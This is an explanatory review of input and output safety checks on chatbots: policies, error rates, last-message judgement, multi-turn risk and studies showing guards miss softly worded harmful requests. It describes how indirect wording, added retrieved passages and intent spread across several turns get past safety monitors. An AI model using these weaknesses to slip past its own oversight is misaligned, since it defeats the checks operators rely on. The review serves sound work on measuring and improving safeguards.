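# Input checks and output checks for language models: what each catches and how reliable each is

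## What do input and output checks do, and how are their mistakes counted?

A guardrail is software around a large language model that checks the text going into the model, the text coming out, or both. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, but that training fails often enough that many operators add a guardrail that can stop an exchange. *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes three layers of defence, from innermost to outermost: safety training inside the model, standing instructions that the operator supplies at run time, and filters on inputs and outputs.

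The program in that outer layer is a guard, a separate classifier or language model that labels a message as allowed or not allowed under a written policy. The guard protects the target model, which is the model that answers the user. In an input check, the guard labels the user's message before the system releases a reply. In an output check, it labels the target model's reply during or after generation. One guard can do both checks, often with separate instructions for each.

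What counts as a mistake depends on the policy a check enforces. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's Llama Guard 3, which covers 13 hazard categories, including defamation, privacy and violent crimes, plus one for abuse of code-running tools. An operator can enforce some categories and leave others off. A request for an explicit love scene might break the rules of a homework helper but be acceptable on a site for novelists, so flagging it can be correct in one product and a false alarm in the other.

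### One request through the system

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) ran a test set through a small chatbot guarded by Jev, a model that returns a probability for whatever judgement the developer specifies. Jev gave one harmless question in the set, "What is suicide?", a harm score of 0.59.

Ordinary application code compares the score with a threshold and decides whether to block. With the threshold at 0.50, the code stopped the question before the target model could answer. In a second arrangement, the code let questions with middling scores through and Jev reviewed the reply instead. The reply to this question scored 0.03 and reached the user. A question about how best to choke an opponent in judo scored 0.88 and its reply scored 0.80, so the user got no answer under either arrangement.

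Lowering a guard's threshold makes it stop more harmful messages, but also more harmless ones. One guard can therefore look better than another just because its threshold is lower. To avoid this, Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts (1%) from real chatbot conversations, and kept that threshold for the rest of the tests.

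A request can end in one of four ways: the input check blocks it before it reaches the target model, the target model refuses it, the output check blocks the model's answer, or the user receives the answer. Users may not notice whether a request was refused or blocked, and some studies count the two together. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes model-level refusals, in which the model writes that it cannot help, from system-level refusals, in which the system returns an error message or nothing.

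A jailbreak is a message written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. For systems with filters, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the prompt passes the input filter, the reply passes the output filter, and a judge model finds that the reply serves the harmful goal.

Checks also add delay. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) calculates the delay of the usual arrangement by adding the times taken by the input filter, the target model and the output filter, plus two network delays if the filters run as outside services. It cites measurements of between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guards. An output check on a finished reply has to wait until the target model stops writing. A streaming check shortens that wait by scoring the reply as the model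 writes it, and can stop the reply partway.

### Four combinations of request and reply

The request and the reply can each be harmless or harmful. The Python question in the table comes from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024); the other examples are invented.

| Request | Reply | Mild example | Correct input label | Correct output label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | "How to kill a Python process?", answered with the right command | Allow | Allow |
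| Harmless | Harmful | A user wants a limerick about a football derby, and the reply contains an ethnic slur | Allow | Flag |
| Harmful | Harmless | A user wants a message that will humiliate a classmate, and the target model declines | Flag | Allow |
| Harmful | Harmful | The same request, and the target model writes the message | Flag | Flag |

In the limerick case, an input check has no slur to find because the target model has not written it yet. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), a theoretical paper on filtering, lists catching dangerous answers to innocent-looking prompts as one of the two purposes of an output filter.

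Harmful requests that get harmless replies cause the most trouble in the statistics, as when a user asks for a humiliating message and the model doesn't write it. Target models refuse many harmful requests, and some of their other replies are harmless too. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, separates outright refusals from admonishing replies, in which the model warns the user or cites the law. The paper trains its own guard to predict whether the reply will be harmful, and it labels both kinds of reply safe, along with ordinary answers to harmless questions.

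They also count it as a mistake when an input check blocks a request that the target model would have handled safely. This standard goes beyond the policy. If the policy forbids asking for the humiliating message, the input check has labelled the request correctly, even though blocking it prevented no harm.

When a model refuses a request, an output check has nothing to catch, so some guards are built to treat refusals as safe. *GLiGuard* (2026) is a classifier that detects refusals as a separate task. When it detects one, it overrides the reply's label and marks the reply safe. Cognetti and Krishnamachari worded their output question so that a refusal did not count as harmful.

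In one test, Xin and colleagues used jailbreaks built on fictional scenarios against the model Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard flagged 88% of the prompts and 0% of the replies, and the judge found no successful attack. Without the attack success rate, readers couldn't tell whether the output check had missed harmful replies or had none to catch.

Papers differ on what an output check should reject. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, the output filter receives the prompt and the answer together and should reject them if either is harmful. Passing a polite refusal of a harmful request is therefore a miss under that definition, but correct under the one in *GLiGuard*.

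### From labels to rates

Set a guard's labels against the correct ones and each message falls into one of four groups: true positives (harmful and flagged, TP), false negatives (harmful and missed, FN), false positives (harmless and flagged, FP) and true negatives (harmless and passed, TN). Three rates describe the guard:

- recall, also called the detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
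- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Two more describe the whole system, target model and guards together:

- false refusal rate = harmless requests that the system declines / all harmless requests
- violation rate = test requests for which a policy-breaking reply reaches the user / all test requests

Recall is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. Xin and colleagues tested several guards on 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics, without jailbreak wording. Llama Guard had a recall of 0.96 and a false positive rate of 0.06. That is about 400 correct flags and 25 false alarms, for a precision of 0.94. Prompt Guard, a small detector that Meta built for attack prompts, had a recall of 1.00 because it flagged every request, including the harmless ones.

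Precision also depends on the proportion of messages that are harmful. Half of that test set was harmful. If only 100 messages in 10,000 were harmful, a guard with Llama Guard's recall and false positive rate would make 96 correct flags and 594 false ones, and its precision would drop from 94% to 14%. A precision figure from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic, where harmful messages are usually rare.

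A guard's false positive rate is easily confused with a system's false refusal rate, which also counts harmless questions that the target model itself refuses. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested an input check on 250 harmless questions. At the 0.50 threshold, it blocked 24, a false positive rate of 9.6%. They counted 27 false refusals, or 10.8%, because the target model appeared to refuse three more. One of those three was actually an ordinary answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties, but the keyword search wrongly flagged it as a refusal.

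Rao and colleagues use the Python question to show why refusals need their own label. A correct answer to it is harmless, and so is a reply that mistakenly refuses to assist with violence. A guard that scores only the harmfulness of replies would pass both, so counting its flags would not reveal that the refusal had failed the user. Their guard, WildGuard, therefore gives three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

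Meta's researchers test for false refusals with borderline prompts, such as a question about stealing the spotlight from a best friend who acts like the main character. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a guard's effect as a change relative to the unguarded model. Checking inputs with Llama Guard 3 raised false refusals in English by 95%, which could mean a rise from 2% to 3.9% of harmless requests, not a rise to 95%.

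The violation rate is the hardest of these to measure because someone has to read the replies. An easier substitute is the share of harmful requests that get any answer. Without a guard, the target model in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test answered 527 of 720 harmful requests, or 73.2%. One of the researchers read a random sample of 40 of those answers and found 34 harmful and six safe. If the same share of all 527 were harmful, the true violation rate would be about 62%, though a sample of 40 leaves a wide margin of error.

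### What a detection rate is a share of

Recall is the share of harmful items that a guard flags. Researchers use three different denominators to calculate it, and the same guard can score very differently depending on which one they choose.

The simplest denominator is the number of harmful requests in the test set. Xin and colleagues divide both the number of flagged prompts and the number of flagged replies by this total, which gives their input and output rates a common base. But the output rate is limited by how often the target model gives harmful replies. If it does so for one request in five, an output check that made no errors would score 20%.

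A second choice is to count only the harmful requests that the target model would answer. Karne argues for this because flagging a request adds nothing if the model would have refused it anyway. To find these requests, he ran the target model without a guard, drew eight replies to each request, and had judge models label every reply as complying, refusing or deflecting. A request counts as answered if at least one of its eight replies complied. Recall on answered requests is the share of them that the guard flags, and a request "leaks" if the guard misses it and the model answers it. The result applies only to that combination of guard and target model, so it has to be measured again if the target model changes.

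Sampling eight replies to each request will not find every request that the model might answer. If the model complies with a request 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight replies complies is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, so the request would be recorded as refused roughly two times in three. A persistent user can try far more than eight times. Catches on "refused" requests are therefore less valuable than catches on answered ones, but they probably still have some value.

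The remaining denominator is the number of harmful replies the model produced. It is the natural one for an output check, because those replies are what the check is meant to stop. Xin and colleagues use a version of it when they report detection separately for the attacks that their judge counted as successful. The number of harmful replies is close to the number of answered requests but not the same, because a model can answer a harmful request harmlessly, as it did in six of the 40 answers that Cognetti and Krishnamachari's team read.

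### An invented example

In this invented example, a test set holds 1,000 harmful requests. The target model would refuse 800 of them and give harmful replies to the other 200. An input check flags 760 of the requests the model would refuse and 90 of those it would answer, for a total of 850. An output check flags 150 of the 200 harmful replies and none of the refusals.

| | Input check | Output check |
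|---|---|---|
| Share flagged of all 1,000 harmful requests | 85% | 15% |
| Share flagged of the 800 that the model would refuse | 95% | 0% |
| Share flagged of the 200 that the model would answer | 45% | 75% |
| Harmful replies that reach the user, with this check alone | 110 | 50 |
| Violation rate, with this check alone | 11% | 5% |

With no guard, 200 harmful replies would reach users. The input check prevents 90 of them with its 850 flags, while the output check prevents 150 with its 150 flags. The output check therefore prevents more harmful replies, though it looks worse on the headline rates, which are 85% for the input check and 15% for the output check.

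The 85% still correctly measures how well the guard recognises harmful requests. An operator who wants to find and suspend abusive accounts would care about that number, whatever the target model did next. The example contains no harmless requests, so it cannot show how often either check would wrongly flag ordinary users, and a guard that flagged every message would get the top score in all five rows.

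Running both checks in sequence changes the denominator of the output check's detection rate again. On its own, the output check catches 150 of the 200 harmful replies, or 75%. When the input check runs first, it stops 90 of the 200 requests that the target model would have answered, so the model produces only 110 harmful replies. If the 50 replies that the output check misses all belong to the stopped requests, its detection rate on the replies produced is 100%. If all 50 are among the remaining 110, it catches 60 of 110, or 55%.

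## Why would a guard judge only the last user message, or only the reply?

A guard that runs both input and output checks receives much the same text for each, a policy and a conversation, so the instruction has to specify whose words to judge. Many guards' instructions also limit the verdict to that speaker's newest message (last-message judgement). The guard may still receive the earlier turns, but only as context.

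### One model, two tasks

Before Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, developers could check a chatbot's traffic with services built for moderating online posts, such as the Perspective API or OpenAI's moderation service. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected in *Llama Guard* that none of these tools distinguished between the risks posed by a user and those posed by an AI assistant. Users generally ask for information and help, and assistants generally provide it, so they treat judging user messages and judging assistant replies as separate tasks.

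Meta's team still used only one model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that they fine-tuned to classify text. They switch it between tasks by changing its instruction. Each input has four parts. The policy is a numbered list of categories, with a plain description of what is safe and unsafe in each. The task type specifies whether to judge the user or the "agent", meaning the assistant. The conversation can contain one or more exchanges. The output format specifies that the model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories on the second. The model's score is the probability it gives to that first word.

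To train the guard to apply only the categories in its input, the researchers took some harmful examples, deleted the violated categories from the policy and changed the correct answer to "safe".

In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the agent suggests stealing one from the zoo. The correct label is "safe" if the task is to judge the user's message, but "unsafe", under the category for criminal planning, if the task is to judge the agent's reply.

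Training one model for both tasks required examples with labels for both the prompt and the reply. The team took only the first message from each of a set of conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. An internal Llama model then wrote new replies, some cooperating and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, which usually attacks models to find their weaknesses, gave each pair four labels: whether the prompt was safe, its category, and the same two for the reply. The team set aside a quarter of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs for testing.

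The red team labelled 6,769 of the prompts and 7,447 of the replies unsafe, so at least 678 pairs must combine a safe prompt with an unsafe reply, as in the tiger example. A single label per pair would have marked those as harmful without showing whether the prompt or the reply was unsafe. Criminal planning accounted for 3,915 prompts and 4,292 replies, but self-harm for only 89 and 96. Every pair was a single exchange, so this dataset did not train the first Llama Guard on long conversations, though the input format allows them.

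### How "only the last" entered the instruction

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows that the prompt for the first Llama Guard ends with an instruction to assess the user or the agent "in the above conversation". In a chat with ten user messages, that could mean the newest one or all ten. For Llama Guard 2, Meta changed the instruction to cover "ONLY THE LAST" user or agent message, and it kept those words for Llama Guard 3 and 4. The template pages give no reason for the change and no measurement of its effect.

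Meta's pages set rules for what the guard receives. In an input check, the developer must leave out the agent's reply. In an output check, according to the pages for versions 3 and 4, the developer must include the user's message along with the reply, because the message provides "important context". In Meta's example for those versions, a user asks about the colour of an apple and then the colour of the sky. The guard receives the whole chat and judges only the answer about the sky.

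*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guards built on the Qwen models. Their templates also limit the verdict to the last user query or the last assistant response. Like WildGuard, these guards label whether a reply is a refusal.

Under the instruction in NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, the guard rates the user's message and the agent's response separately as "safe" or "unsafe" in a single run. However, a system meant to block a request before generating anything still has to judge the user's message first.

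### Do the reasons for it hold up?

The argument that users and assistants need different policies is clearest for categories that mainly concern replies. Llama Guard 3's policy forbids specialised medical advice, but a user who asks about a drug dose hasn't given any. One rule in the first Llama Guard's guidelines applied only to replies. If a user hinted at harming themselves, a reply without links to health resources counted as inappropriate, even if it was entirely supportive.

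Meta uses the same policy for user messages and model replies, though. In Llama Guard 2 to 4, the full category descriptions list what AI models "should not create", and the guard applies the same list to users. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) points out that this shared taxonomy leaves the task instruction to distinguish between the two. The guard has to learn from its training examples what a forbidden request looks like.

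Qwen3Guard's definitions differ more between user queries and model replies. Its middle label, "controversial", is for messages that aren't plainly unsafe. For a query, the label depends partly on whether the intent or the possible replies could be misinterpreted. For a reply, it depends on whether a different context or audience could make the text risky or offensive.

Whatever the policy, a prompt and its reply often need different labels. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sent about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and had a judge model label 41,944 replies. The prompt's label matched the reply's label in 50.46% of pairs. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies were labeled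 harmful.

Definitions explain some of that gap. In two of the four prompt collections, "malicious" means an attempt to override the model's instructions, whether or not it asks for anything harmful. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) avoids this problem by using the same severity scale for prompts and replies. Trained annotators at Microsoft labelled 1,250 prompts and their replies independently, from 0 (safe) to 3 (high), for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The replies came from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 with content filters off. The reply was less severe than the prompt in 61% of the exchanges, equally severe in 36%, and more severe in 3.2% (40 exchanges).

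Thirty-two of those 40 began with a prompt that the annotators had labelled safe in every category. A system that reviewed replies only when the prompt was harmful would miss all 32, or 23% of the 141 harmful replies in the set, even with perfect prompt labels. Most of the 32 were mild, with 29 at the lowest harmful severity level and none at the highest. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and severity level, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

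Operators also respond differently to a bad request and a bad reply. They can block a bad request, warn the user, or count the message towards a suspension. If the reply is bad, they can withhold it and have the target model try again. In the tiger case, a warning would punish the user for an innocent question when they needed a better answer. A single label for the whole exchange doesn't show whether the request or the reply was bad, so operators can't use it to choose a response. This is a good reason to judge the speakers separately, but not a reason to disregard a user's earlier messages.

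A guard might judge only the last user message, or only the reply, so that an earlier violation doesn't block the rest of the conversation. For example, a user might ask for a forged doctor's note, get a refusal, and then ask for help with a cover letter. A guard that looks for unsafe content anywhere in the user's messages would correctly flag the conversation on every later turn, and the user would never get the cover letter.

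*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that datasets disagree about what makes a conversation a jailbreak. Some count any attempt by the user, while others require the assistant to produce disallowed content. Under the broader definition, one refused attempt permanently labels the whole conversation a jailbreak, so a live filter built on that definition would keep blocking users after they had moved on.

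Labeling replies separately also keeps a refusal from inheriting the label of the request it refused. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited the training data for two families of guards and found that almost all refusals were labeled harmless. WildGuardMix, the training set for WildGuard, contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, which trains the GuardReasoner guards, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labeled harmful. A guard trained on such a strong pattern can mistake the wording of a refusal for proof that the rest of the reply is safe.

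### What the guard is shown

A guard often needs context to judge a reply, because the same words can be acceptable after one message and harmful after another. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "I think so", which is harmless on its own but harmful as a reply to a racist claim.

The DiaSafety dataset covers replies that look safe alone but may be unsafe in context. It has 11,492 pairs of a message and a reply, drawn from Reddit conversations, existing datasets and chatbot output. Replies were kept only if they looked safe to annotators who saw them alone. They were then labelled in context, partly with the help of classifiers, and 5,181 were labelled unsafe.

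The team trained classifiers on these pairs with and without the preceding message. Including the message raised the overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 70.6% to 84.0%. The benefit varied by type of harm. F1 rose from 63.0% to 85.2% for replies that insult the user indirectly, but only from 90.9% to 94.5% for unqualified medical advice, because medical advice is usually recognisable without the question. The researchers chose these replies because their safety depended on context, so the average gain on ordinary traffic would probably be smaller.

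Context can also cause false alarms. In the same experiment, Sun and colleagues tried two existing toxicity detectors, Perspective API and Detoxify, on the reply alone and then on the message and reply joined. With the reply alone, both tools missed nearly all the unsafe replies. Adding the message raised their F1 on unsafe replies from about 10% to 57%, but lowered their F1 on safe ones.

If the test set had the same mix of safe and unsafe replies as the whole dataset, the published scores imply that the detectors wrongly flagged roughly 2% to 3% of harmless replies when they saw only the reply, and roughly 41% to 46% when they saw both messages. The paper suggests that toxic language in the first message accounts for some of the extra detections. Such language probably accounts for many of the extra false alarms too. However, these tools were built to score one piece of text and had no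 instructions about which part to judge.

Modern guards do have that instruction, and they seem to handle harmful prompts much better. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 6,998 prompt-reply pairs, of which 3.56% had harmful replies. Given only the prompt, the guard had a precision of 0.052 and a recall of 0.731, which works out to about 3,500 flags. Adding the reply raised precision to 0.174 and lowered recall to 0.446, which reduces the number of flags to about 640.

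About 530 of those 640 flags were still false alarms. The study doesn't show how many the prompt caused. Even if every false alarm fell on one of the test set's roughly 3,800 harmless replies to prompts labelled malicious, the guard would have wrongly flagged about 14% of those replies. The share flagged because of the prompt is probably lower, because some alarms will have had other causes. Llama Guard 3 also applied its own policy, while the judge model checked only whether the reply complied with a malicious intent.

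A guard can flag a harmless reply because of its own wording. Hu and colleagues examined 329 errors that a language model made when grading the severity of replies, and 233 were false positives. They coded 47% of the errors as confusion over educational or explanatory framing, and 44% as overreaction to particular words. For instance, a reply that explains the warning signs of self-harm has to mention self-harm. Removing the prompt from the guard's input would not fix such mistakes.

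To isolate the effect of context, an experiment has to keep the reply fixed and change only the text around it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) did this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the user's question. The study used 6,795 harmful questions and 54,179 replies from eight models. Five guards, including Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, judged each reply twice, once with the question alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages added to the question.

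The added passages changed an average of 8.4% of the verdicts on replies, with a range of 5% to 15% across guards. The researchers read 150 of the changed verdicts and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. When the guards judged the harmful questions, 10.9% of verdicts changed, and 72% of those changes were for the worse. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable input check, with 24% of its verdicts changing.

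On 1,569 harmless questions, the passages changed about 14% of input verdicts, but two thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. So encyclopedia text seems to push input checks towards "safe" regardless of the question, which reduces false alarms but also makes the checks miss more harmful questions. A single passage caused most of the harmful effect, and further passages added little.

She and colleagues then told the guards to ignore any retrieved documents. This made all five output checks slightly more consistent. Three of the five input checks also changed their verdicts less often, but in four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were errors. Other text in the input can therefore still affect a guard's verdict even when the guard is told to judge only one message. Developers should include the context that a verdict depends on and leave out other text.

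### When the purpose is spread over several messages

The main cost of last-message judgement is that a harmful purpose may not show in any single message. A user might ask for a series of harmless facts about a private person, such as their employer, their gym and their usual train, which together reveal where to find them. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation. They define it by three conditions:

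- the conversation as a whole breaks the policy
- every turn scores below the guard's threshold when judged alone
- a score that takes the history into account goes above its own threshold.

These conditions apply to a guard that sees one turn at a time. A guard that judges the last message with the earlier ones as context has a better chance because the evidence is in its input, but whether it uses that evidence depends on its training and instructions. *TRACE* (2026) rewrites the Llama Guard 3 instruction so that the guard still assesses the last message but must also consider how the user's requests are changing and what they are building towards. An innocent-looking message then counts as unsafe if the conversation is steering towards harm. This partly brings back the problem of old violations, although a user who has clearly changed the subject should still pass.

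Recent comparisons suggest that judging whole conversations instead of single turns can make a large difference, but they don't isolate its effect. *LLaVAShield* (2025), which presents a guard for conversations with images, tests several guards on 129 dialogues in which both the user's and the assistant's sides are unsafe. Llama Guard 4, judging single turns, detected 25.58% of the unsafe user inputs. A text-only Qwen3Guard detected 15.50% and an image-only guard 14.73%. Combined, the three detected 38.76%, counting any flag as a detection. The LLaVAShield guard, which considers text and images across turns, detected 89.92%.

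That gap could come from how much of the dialogue each guard judges, but the guards also differ in their training and in whether they can process images. All 129 dialogues were unsafe, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. A cleaner test would run one guard twice on the same conversations, changing only how much of each conversation it judges, and would include harmless conversations of similar length.

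A guard can score well on a badly built test set just by counting messages. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik examined CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations, and found that every harmful conversation had three user messages while every harmless one had a single message, so a program that looked only at length would get a perfect score. They therefore built their own benchmark of synthetic conversations, all with eight turns, and paired the harmful ones with harmless versions on the same topics.

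They reported results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the synthetic conversations, small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both reached about 1.0 when they scored the full transcript. On 972 conversations written by people, each with three user messages, Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997, while Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695.

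So a guard given the full transcript may still miss the pattern, and a near-perfect score on synthetic text may not carry over to real users. Qwen3Guard's high score may also partly reflect differences in subject or style between the harmful and harmless conversations, because the 750 harmful ones came from CoSafe and the 222 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared publicly. All these figures are for full transcripts, so they don't measure how many of the same conversations a guard would have caught by judging only the last message.

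### Separate scores for intent and content

Berlin and Swanda of Cisco propose another way to divide the judgement, which gives each conversation two yes-or-no labels for each category of harm. "Intent" means that someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and "content" means that harmful material appeared. Both labels cover the full conversation, because a conversation can turn harmful gradually and a reply can look harmless without the messages that led to it.

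The table shows what each combination means for harassment. The last example is invented; the others adapt cases from the paper.

| Intent | Content | Example | What it tells the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker, and the model refuses | Someone tested the system and it held |
| No | Yes | A user asks for a summary of a forum thread, and the summary repeats abuse of a real person | Harmful material appeared after an innocent request |
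| Yes | Yes | A user asks for the defamatory message, and the model writes it | The safeguards failed |
| No | No | A user asks what counts as harassment at work | Nothing to act on |

Operators can then choose which label to act on. A consumer chatbot might block only harmful content and ignore intent, since asking isn't necessarily a violation. A company might log every case of intent, even when the model refused, so that its security team can find repeat abusers.

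The labels don't fully replace a judgement of each speaker, because content can come from the model, a retrieved document, a software tool or the user. If a user pastes in an abusive message and asks for help reporting it, the harmful material is present but the system didn't produce it. Berlin and Swanda therefore treat a conversation with both labels as a failure of the safeguards only if the system produced or surfaced the material. To apply that rule, an operator also needs to know where the material came from.

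Intent is also hard to label consistently, because annotators have to guess someone's purpose. Berlin and Swanda gave annotators a detailed definition of non-violent crime and 392 test items from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Three human annotators were not unanimous on intent for 30.1% of items. Three language models given the same definition were not unanimous for 8.4%.

The models disagreed much less often when they were given longer definitions. On real ChatGPT conversations, with a paragraph-length definition of harassment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about intent in 24.1 of every 1,000 conversations and about content in 47.2. With a definition of more than 300 lines, those rates fell to 1.0 and 1.5. Agreement between models doesn't prove that their labels are right. The researchers found that many of the remaining disputes were about how suspicious a reader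 should be of the user.

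## What can a guard learn from the user's message alone?

An input check usually runs before the target model has replied, so the guard has to infer from the request what the user wants and what the model would probably say. The chance that a request ends in harm is the chance that the model answers it, multiplied by the chance that the answer is harmful. Most guards check only whether the message breaks a written policy, without estimating either chance, and the operator treats the result as a sign of what would follow.

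### What the message shows

The user's message can reveal some of what an operator needs to know, such as a harmful purpose stated outright or wording that resembles a known attack. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, includes an input check that looks for both. The check first compares the message with patterns typical of harmless questions and lets it through if it matches. It screens all other messages with a set of rules for known harmful requests and with Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector for jailbreaks and other attempts to manipulate the model. If either finds a problem, the check rejects the message.

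An input check can also find personal data, such as a customer's card number, before the target model receives it. *guardscope* (2026), a study of controls on AI agents, mentions Presidio, a component that detects and redacts sensitive content in data sent to software tools. An output check runs too late to do this, because the model has already received the data.

The user's message doesn't show how the model will reply, though. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a guard for replies, gives the example of a request for arson techniques that the model might answer safely by explaining how investigators study fires. An input check also can't predict a harmful reply to an innocent request, as in the limerick example.

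Predicting from the request alone whether the reply will be unsafe is hardest for dual-use requests, which can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) sorts replies to such requests into four kinds: a refusal, a high-level answer, a concrete answer to a safer version of the task, and a direct answer to the original request. Direct answers are often unsafe. An input check has to give the request one label without knowing which kind of reply the model will write.

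OpenAI changed its safety training partly because of this problem. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards safe and helpful replies, instead of teaching the model to refuse whenever a request seems to have a bad purpose. A model trained this way can give a safe partial answer to a borderline question, but not if an input check blocks the question first.

Whether a prompt draws a harmful reply also depends on which model answers it. Of the roughly 6,000 prompts that Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues sent to seven models, 8.5% drew a harmful reply from at least one model. Only 3.5% of those prompts, or about 18, drew a harmful reply from all seven. A guard that sees only the prompt would give it the same label whichever model replies, so for most of the risky prompts the label would be wrong for some of the models.

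### The same request in three wordings

Karne found in tests that guards tend to miss the requests that the target model answers. These misses matter more than missed requests that the model would refuse anyway.

He used 647 harmful requests from three public collections: 193 from Aegis 2.0, 168 from HarmBench and 286 from StrongREJECT. Each request appeared at three levels of explicitness. The indirect version implied the aim, the direct version stated it plainly, and the blunt version stated it without softening. One version was the original, and a language model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, wrote the other two. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then checked that all three asked for the same thing and differed clearly in explicitness.

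Two people then reviewed 100 of these sets. They judged that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt versions, so the contrast between the indirect version and the other two is the most reliable part of the design.

The target model was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. Across eight replies to each version, it answered 340 of the 647 requests in indirect form (53%), 71 in direct form (11%) and 12 in blunt form (2%).

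For 344 requests, the model refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a softer one. To check whether the model was sensibly answering a milder question, Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original request. Both graders rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Human annotators read 200 of the answers and rated nearly all of them harmful.

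Karne then gave the requests, without any replies, to four guards: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, which reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. Each guard's threshold allowed a 1% false positive rate on 10,000 harmless prompts. The table shows each guard's recall on the indirect versions and how many of the 344 requests it missed in a wording that the model answered.

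| Guard | Recall on the 307 requests the model refused | Recall on the 340 it answered | Ratio | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |

All four guards caught a smaller share of the requests that the model answered than of those it refused, though the gap varied greatly. These figures imply that the model refused about 85% of the indirect requests flagged by Llama Guard 3, compared with only about half of those flagged by gpt-oss-safeguard. The gap for gpt-oss-safeguard was wider on directly worded requests, where it caught 78% of those refused and 39% of those answered. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed between identical runs, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

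AUROC, a more common measure, obscures much of this weakness. Qwen3Guard's AUROC on the indirect requests was 0.85, which seems high, but the guard caught about a quarter of the answered ones. AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms for a real product.

Lowering the threshold helps some guards more than others. At a 10% false positive rate, the number of requests WildGuard missed fell from 177 to 39 out of 344, while Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. But few operators could accept a false alarm on one in ten harmless messages.

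Recall also depends on the harmless prompts used to set the thresholds. When Karne reset the thresholds using prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chats, Qwen3Guard's misses rose from 245 to 330. The guards' absolute recall would therefore probably differ on another operator's traffic. The gap remained, however, and its ratio grew for every guard.

### Is explicit wording the cause?

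The ratios don't prove that wording causes the gap, because the model might answer milder requests, which the guards might reasonably score lower. Karne checked eight categories of harm separately. In every category, the four guards combined had recall 1.13 to 1.88 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones. Severity can still vary within a category, so this check only partly answers the objection.

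Comparing different wordings of the same request gives better evidence. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the requests in indirect form, 77% in direct form and 94% in blunt form. gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 59%, 74% and 76%. As the wording softened, the guards became less likely to flag the request and the model became more likely to answer it. Karne concludes that the model and the guards share a shortcut of treating explicit wording as evidence of harm.

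He looked for the same pattern in the models' activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts gives a "harm direction", and a request's position along it gives a harm reading. The reading for the 344 requests fell by 3.8 standard deviations in Gemma between the blunt version and the softest version that the model answered. It fell by 2.1 in Qwen3Guard.

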